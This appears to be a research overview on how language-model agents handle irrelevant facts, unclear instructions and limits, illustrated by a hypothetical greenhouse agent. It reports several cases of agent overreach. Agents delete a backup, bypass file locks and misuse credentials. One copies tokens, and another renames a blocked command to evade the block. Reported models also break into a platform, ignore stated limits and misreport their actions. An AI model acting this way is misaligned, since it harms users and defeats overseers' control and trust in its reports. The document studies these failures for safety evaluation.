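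Yudkowsky's list suggests dividing a system into a planner with narrow knowledge and a checker with somewhat wider knowledge. The checker answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether a one-day plan will have effects over the next year, and the planner never uses the answers to improve its plans. If the planner could keep revising its plans until the checker raised no alarm, it might find one that was still dangerous but that the checker failed to recognise. In the greenhouse, the planner would know about the heater and the generator, and the checker would also know about fumes and neighbours. The checker could then raise an alarm about the generator without giving the planner new things to pursue.

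Operators could instead let the agent think about anything and limit only how it affects the world. *Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* treats limits on reasoning as mostly unnecessary for a good tool, except perhaps where the reasoning itself has side effects. A commenter on the essay proposes a whitelist of causal pathways, the routes by which an action produces its effects. The agent would describe its plan, including expected side effects, and use only routes its operators had approved. If it discovered a new effect halfway through, it would stop safely and ask. The grower might approve the heater and messages to her phone, but not purchases or calls to the utility.

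This would prevent most of the harm in the greenhouse examples, but it depends on the agent knowing enough to predict its effects. It wouldn't stop the agent from studying solar storms all night, so the grower would still need to limit computing time. The commenter also finds the proposal circular, because asking for approval is itself a way of influencing the operators. The commenter's only solution is to build a few approved routes into the agent from the start.

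## What do language-model agents do with irrelevant facts and unclear instructions?

Many language-model agents now have the kind of access the greenhouse agent has, and researchers have tested how they handle irrelevant information and missing limits. The results can lump together three different behaviours. Suppose the greenhouse agent's files happen to include a bulletin about solar activity. A distracted agent works the bulletin into its plan simply because it has read it. An agent that guesses assumes without evidence that it may spend money, and orders a generator. An agent that overreaches orders the generator to improve the seedlings' chances of survival, despite having good reason to think that the grower would object.

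The cauldron argument, in which a maximiser keeps adding precautions to reduce the remaining risk, predicts overreach but not distraction or guessing. Tidier files would help a distracted agent, and clearer instructions would help one that guesses, but neither would reliably stop an agent that overreaches.

### Irrelevant sentences and longer reasoning

The early tests used school arithmetic. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added irrelevant information to word problems and found that models solved far fewer of them. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant information helped, as did having it solve each problem several times and taking the most common answer. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) built each problem from a graph of its reasoning steps and attached irrelevant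 material at chosen points. The irrelevant material affected which steps the models followed and how well they did the arithmetic. Training on problems with strong distractors helped, even with types of problem not included in the training.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by one to five irrelevant mathematical snippets, and has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. The researchers wrote 2,500 such questions. To compare different lengths of reasoning, they either asked the model for a certain amount of it or let the model reason freely five times per question and ranked the attempts by length.

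Claude Opus 4 answered almost every question correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent with long reasoning. When given five distractors and no set reasoning length, DeepSeek R1 was right on 70 per cent of its shortest attempts and 30 per cent of its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less, perhaps partly because its reasoning was shorter. The models' written reasoning often included the simple answer but then returned to the irrelevant snippets, apparently in an attempt to use everything in the prompt, which is a small version of Fodor's problem of when to stop thinking.

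Another of their tasks is closer to the greenhouse, because the distracting facts are plausible causes. The model had to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time had the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Showing it other students' habits and grades largely corrected this. Records of past nights might also help a greenhouse agent, by showing that heaters and doors cause nearly all the trouble.

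Models can also misjudge a task because it looks familiar. Gema and colleagues wrote a question that resembled the famous puzzle about how likely two people in a room are to share a birthday, but it asked only how many rooms there were. Models recognised the puzzle and tried to apply its complicated solution. When the researchers asked for a set amount of reasoning, o3 did better with more distractors, probably because the distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

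However, longer reasoning did no such harm on standard arithmetic tests, including the one by Shi and colleagues. The models in these experiments are also more than a year old. *QMFOL* (2026) tested newer ones on logic problems with distracting rules, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy than most. It also found that adding 600 tokens of filler to the problems did hardly any harm to the model that had done worst with the distractors. This suggests that a long log of uneventful nights would matter less in the greenhouse than one plausible page about the Sun.

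*DERELAB* (2026) gave models new information while they worked on a problem, some of it irrelevant to the answer. In the easier version, an irrelevant update made the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrongly change its answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for GPT-5.1. But GPT-5.1's confidence changed only about 1.3 times as much after a relevant update as after an irrelevant one. In most of the other models, irrelevant updates shifted confidence at least as much as relevant ones under some conditions. Irrelevant facts can therefore affect a model's confidence even when it keeps the right answer, which could matter when two plans are almost equally good.

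### Files, tools and stray instructions

An agent also reads files, web pages and the output of its tools. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) took 2,766 questions from 11 existing test sets and added a random document, an unrelated chat or a misleading passage that resembled the question.

| Model | Nothing added | Random document | Unrelated chat | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
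| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |

These averages are harmonic means, which a few low scores pull down sharply, so they exaggerate the typical loss. With a misleading passage, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 84 to 33 per cent on one set of questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 per cent on competition mathematics. A passage that resembles the question may also give false clues, so some of the loss probably comes from relying on a bad source.

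The models did better on clean questions but worse on noisy ones when the researchers gave them tools such as a search function and a calculator. The agents treated what the tools returned as reliable, and early mistakes carried over into later steps. Training helped somewhat, raising a small model's average score on questions with misleading passages from 24.6 to 31.5 when the researchers rewarded correct answers, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded it for picking out the helpful information.

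*DuMateBench* (2026) ran a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, in five agent programs and cluttered their workspaces with backups, old versions and files with conflicting values. With the most clutter, the programs' scores fell by between 1.7 and 20 percentage points. Since all five used the same model, much of an agent's resistance to clutter seems to come from the software around it. The program whose score fell least shares its name with the benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful.

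Irrelevant tools seem to do much less harm than irrelevant files. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) found that the accuracy of five models hardly changed as look-alikes of the right tools replaced the other unneeded ones, and that the models confused the tools' sources only about 1 per cent of the time. This may be because a tool usually comes with a description of what it does, while an outdated file can look exactly like a current one.

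Text that reads like an instruction is harder for models to ignore. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) found that larger models follow stray instructions in reference text more often than smaller ones, apparently because they treat incidental remarks as requirements. But an agent can't ignore everything it reads, because some of it supplies details missing from the user's request.

Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, test both sides of this. They took 89 command-line tasks, removed something necessary from each instruction, and put it where the agent would probably come across it, next to an unrelated instruction such as one to create a marker file. They score an agent by

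task alignment = U × R,

where U is how often it solves the task after seeing the missing information, counting only tasks it can solve with full instructions, and R is how often it ignores the unrelated instruction after seeing it.

| Model | Used the missing information (U) | Ignored the unrelated instruction (R) | Task alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 72% | 52% | 37% |
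| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks but had one of the lower alignment scores. The models usually finished the job and also carried out the unrelated instruction. Six defences against planted instructions didn't solve the problem, because they often made agents also ignore the information the task had left out. Creating a marker file doesn't help the task succeed, so an agent that cared only about success would have no reason to do it. These agents did too much because they followed instructions, so the result is poor evidence for the cauldron argument.

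### Asking or assuming

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* points out that users seldom say what must not change. It also cites 2023 work in which unclear instructions led agents to make unjustified assumptions and take risky actions. It suggests that the prompt could tell agents to act cautiously or that agents could ask questions, but an agent can ask only if it notices that something is missing.

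Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested how agents handle missing information by removing one or two details from tasks the agents could otherwise do, at least in part. A missing detail could be part of the goal, a constraint such as a spending limit, an input such as a file's location, or background knowledge. The researchers first ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing details mattered. Some tasks became impossible, some gave varying results, and in others the agents worked out what was missing. The final set has 285 altered tasks. The researchers then let the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing information.

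| Model | Asked, tool-use tasks | Solved, without and with asking | Asked, coding tasks | Solved, without and with asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

Here "solved" means at least one of three attempts succeeded. With complete instructions, the three models solved 87 to 100 per cent of the tool-use tasks, so asking recovered much but not all of the loss. Coding agents may ask less because they can find many of the missing details in the program itself. Still, GPT-5.2 gained 22 points on the coding tasks by asking.

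On the tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 92 per cent without asking when only background knowledge was missing, but 37 per cent when a constraint was missing. When it could ask, it solved about 78 per cent of the tasks missing a constraint. The grower mostly left out constraints, such as her spending limit and end date. Her agent's problem is easier in one respect, because any low spending limit would have suited her, whereas the tasks usually had one right value for the missing constraint.

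Vague wording could be worse than a missing detail. Agents often made a confident but wrong guess about what a phrase such as "the file" meant, while a missing detail may have made them notice that they had to ask. The grower's order sounds complete, so her agent may not notice that the order lacks a spending limit.

An agent can also ask too much. A model used to judge the questions classed some as unnecessary in 38 per cent of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any. Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. Across 300 runs, it asked 266 questions when told the user was waiting to answer and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. Asking raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so the average gain per question was larger when it asked fewer. This is roughly how an agent would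 behave if it weighed the value of information, although Pu and colleagues leave a full calculation of the benefits and drawbacks of asking to future work.

Researchers can train agents to ask for clarification when they need it. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6 per cent of vague instructions. Across vague and clear instructions, it judged correctly 84 per cent of the time whether a question was necessary. The second figure is more informative, because an agent that asked about every instruction would score even higher on the first. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent questions a simulated client before writing software, and the benchmark scores its understanding of the requirements separately from the software.

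All of these tests mostly measure whether the agent found out what the user wanted done, and much less whether it left everything else alone. Pu and colleagues' coding tasks require the program's other tests to keep passing, which protects the rest of the program but nothing outside it. When the researchers read through the runs, they noticed some agents cutting corners and removing restrictions.

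### Actions nobody asked for

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents interfere with things they should leave alone. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only backup of production passwords. Three of the four agent products in this example deleted the backup. The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, and every task can be completed without going beyond what the user allowed.

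In a paired comparison, the agent product Claude Code never went too far when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs without that statement. Removing the statement raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points for every model that the products had in common. Qu and colleagues treat this as a problem for test design, because an agent that reads the limits in its prompt doesn't have to infer them. Somebody like the grower might prevent most of the trouble by adding one sentence to her order. The result also suggests that most of these actions were wrong guesses about what the user would allow. If the agents had been willing to ignore limits in order to finish, the statement should have made less difference.

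The software around the model mattered even more than the choice of model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went too far in 1.1 to 27.7 per cent of runs, depending on the product it ran in. The lowest rates came from a product that asks before continuing.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tried to make such tests realistic. They cut real coding sessions off partway and had another model continue as the user, steering towards a situation in which the agent could go too far. They used 100 sessions, three situations and three agents.

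| Situation | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.6 Terra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions, and the agent changes files | 15% | 6% | 31% |
| The agent gets around a lock on a file, lowest and highest rates | 87–94% | 87–94% | 87–94% |
| The same, with a written rule against it | 0% | 0% | 13% |

The agents misused a colleague's password or access token in only 1 to 6 per cent of runs. But in some of these runs the agent never came across the colleague's credentials, so the test may underestimate how often agents would misuse credentials they found.

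Agents that change files in answer to a question seem to be guessing what the user wants. In one run, Kimi K3 considered that the user wanted an explanation and "possibly implementation", and then edited a file. Their behavior with locked files is harder to interpret, because an agent may mistake a lock for a fault that it should repair. A written rule helps to distinguish such misunderstandings from deliberate workarounds. With the rule in place, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra stopped overriding locks completely, which suggests that they had misjudged what the user allowed. In some runs Kimi K3 knew the rule and looked for a way around it, although in one it unlocked the file by reflex, reread the rule and then left the file unchanged.

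Lim and Neo also cite examples that developers found in ordinary use of their models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol copied access tokens to another computer to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep running. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 got around a block on a command by renaming it. These are clearer cases of overreach, because the agent worked around a limit to finish its task. In the greenhouse, an agent might similarly use a neighbour's card after finding the grower's blocked.

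An agent can also overreach by reading data without authorisation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes this from taking actions that the task didn't authorise. Reading a user's bank activity to help plan a trip is an example of the first, and calling an airport is an example of the second. An agent trying to raise its chance of success would probably start by reading data, since that seems easy and harmless. The greenhouse agent could read the grower's bank statements to estimate how much she would pay for a generator.

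### OpenAI's tests and the model it shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test scored them.

After that incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol. It cautions that the model may sometimes recognise that it is being tested, which limits what such evaluations show.

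The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same two models and got nearly the opposite result. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on software that others rely on in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. In some tests Astra carried on after being told explicitly that every target not on a list was off limits. It sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds but took it anyway, because it considered the action harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

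The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and notes that Astra may have behaved differently because it realised that the targets were simulated. Its figures count completed attacks, so part of the increase could reflect a more capable model completing more of the attacks it attempts, rather than a greater willingness to overreach. But skill can't explain the runs in which Astra recognised the limit and ignored it. Those runs also give less reason to hope that an agent will learn limits along with language, because Astra understood the limit and still didn't respect it. OpenAI's result of 0 per cent may be accurate for its own type of test but not for others.

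On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model tended to go beyond what its users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

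Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* also reports that the model had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within limits. This is good evidence that the two can conflict, and that better task performance doesn't automatically bring more restraint. It doesn't show what caused the problem, which OpenAI still plans to investigate.

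### What a direct test would measure

None of these experiments tests whether an agent that is already likely to succeed will consider remote facts to improve its chances further. In the distraction tests, the researchers gave the agent the irrelevant fact. The clearest cases of overreach occurred when something blocked the task, so the agent was likely to fail unless it did something unusual.

Current measures could also miss the behaviour. Qu and colleagues count an unauthorised action only if it changes something or reads from a place listed as sensitive, so an agent could read a public space-weather site for hours and still get a perfect score.

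The closest experiment points away from the cauldron argument, because its agents didn't take every opportunity to raise their chance of success. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that came across complete solutions while they were working. In one set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in about 80 per cent of runs but used it in 37 to 50 per cent. In more than 90 per cent of attempts at another set, they saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7 per cent. The researchers conclude that agents mostly look for information they expect and fail to react to surprises. The agents might also have regarded using a ready-made solution as cheating.

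A direct test could use a simulated greenhouse and change one thing at a time. The three explanations predict different results.

| Change | Distracted agent | Guessing agent | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the solar bulletin from its files | Stops mentioning storms | Changes little | Looks for a forecast itself |
| Accept a 5 per cent risk and forbid purchases | Still mentions storms | Stops buying things | Continues with free checks, unless the limit changes its objective |
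| Add a second heater and a battery | Changes little | Changes little | Turns its attention to storms |

The last row matters most because it makes success more likely without mentioning the Sun. The researchers would record how often the agent mentions a storm, how much reasoning it spends on one, what it looks up, and what it buys or changes. They would also measure how much work it does after finding an adequate plan. If the seedlings are worth €2,000 and each check costs a cent, an agent that counts costs should stop checking when no further check is likely to lower the risk of losing them by at least 1 in 200,000, while a maximiser that ignores costs would continue until it ran out of time.

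The test would also need a job in which the Sun does matter, such as steering a tractor by satellite navigation. Otherwise an agent that knew nothing about space weather would look sensible. Researchers could adapt *DERELAB*'s comparison and measure how much the agent's effort changes after it sees a relevant fact and after it sees an irrelevant one. They should also include causes of failure that people write about less.

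Existing tests offer some useful methods. *ScopeBench* (2026) gives agents the same task with no statement of scope, a casual one or a formal one, and judges each action as well as the result. An agent that tries to break a limit and fails is still counted as breaking it. Continuing real sessions would make the test less obvious to the agent. Only five of Lim and Neo's 900 continuations contained any sign that the agent suspected a test.

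The test would need many runs, because the behaviour may be rare. If an agent doesn't show it in n independent runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred nights without the behaviour would therefore still be consistent with a rate of almost 1 per cent. With a million greenhouse agents, that rate could mean nearly 10,000 unwanted generators in one night.
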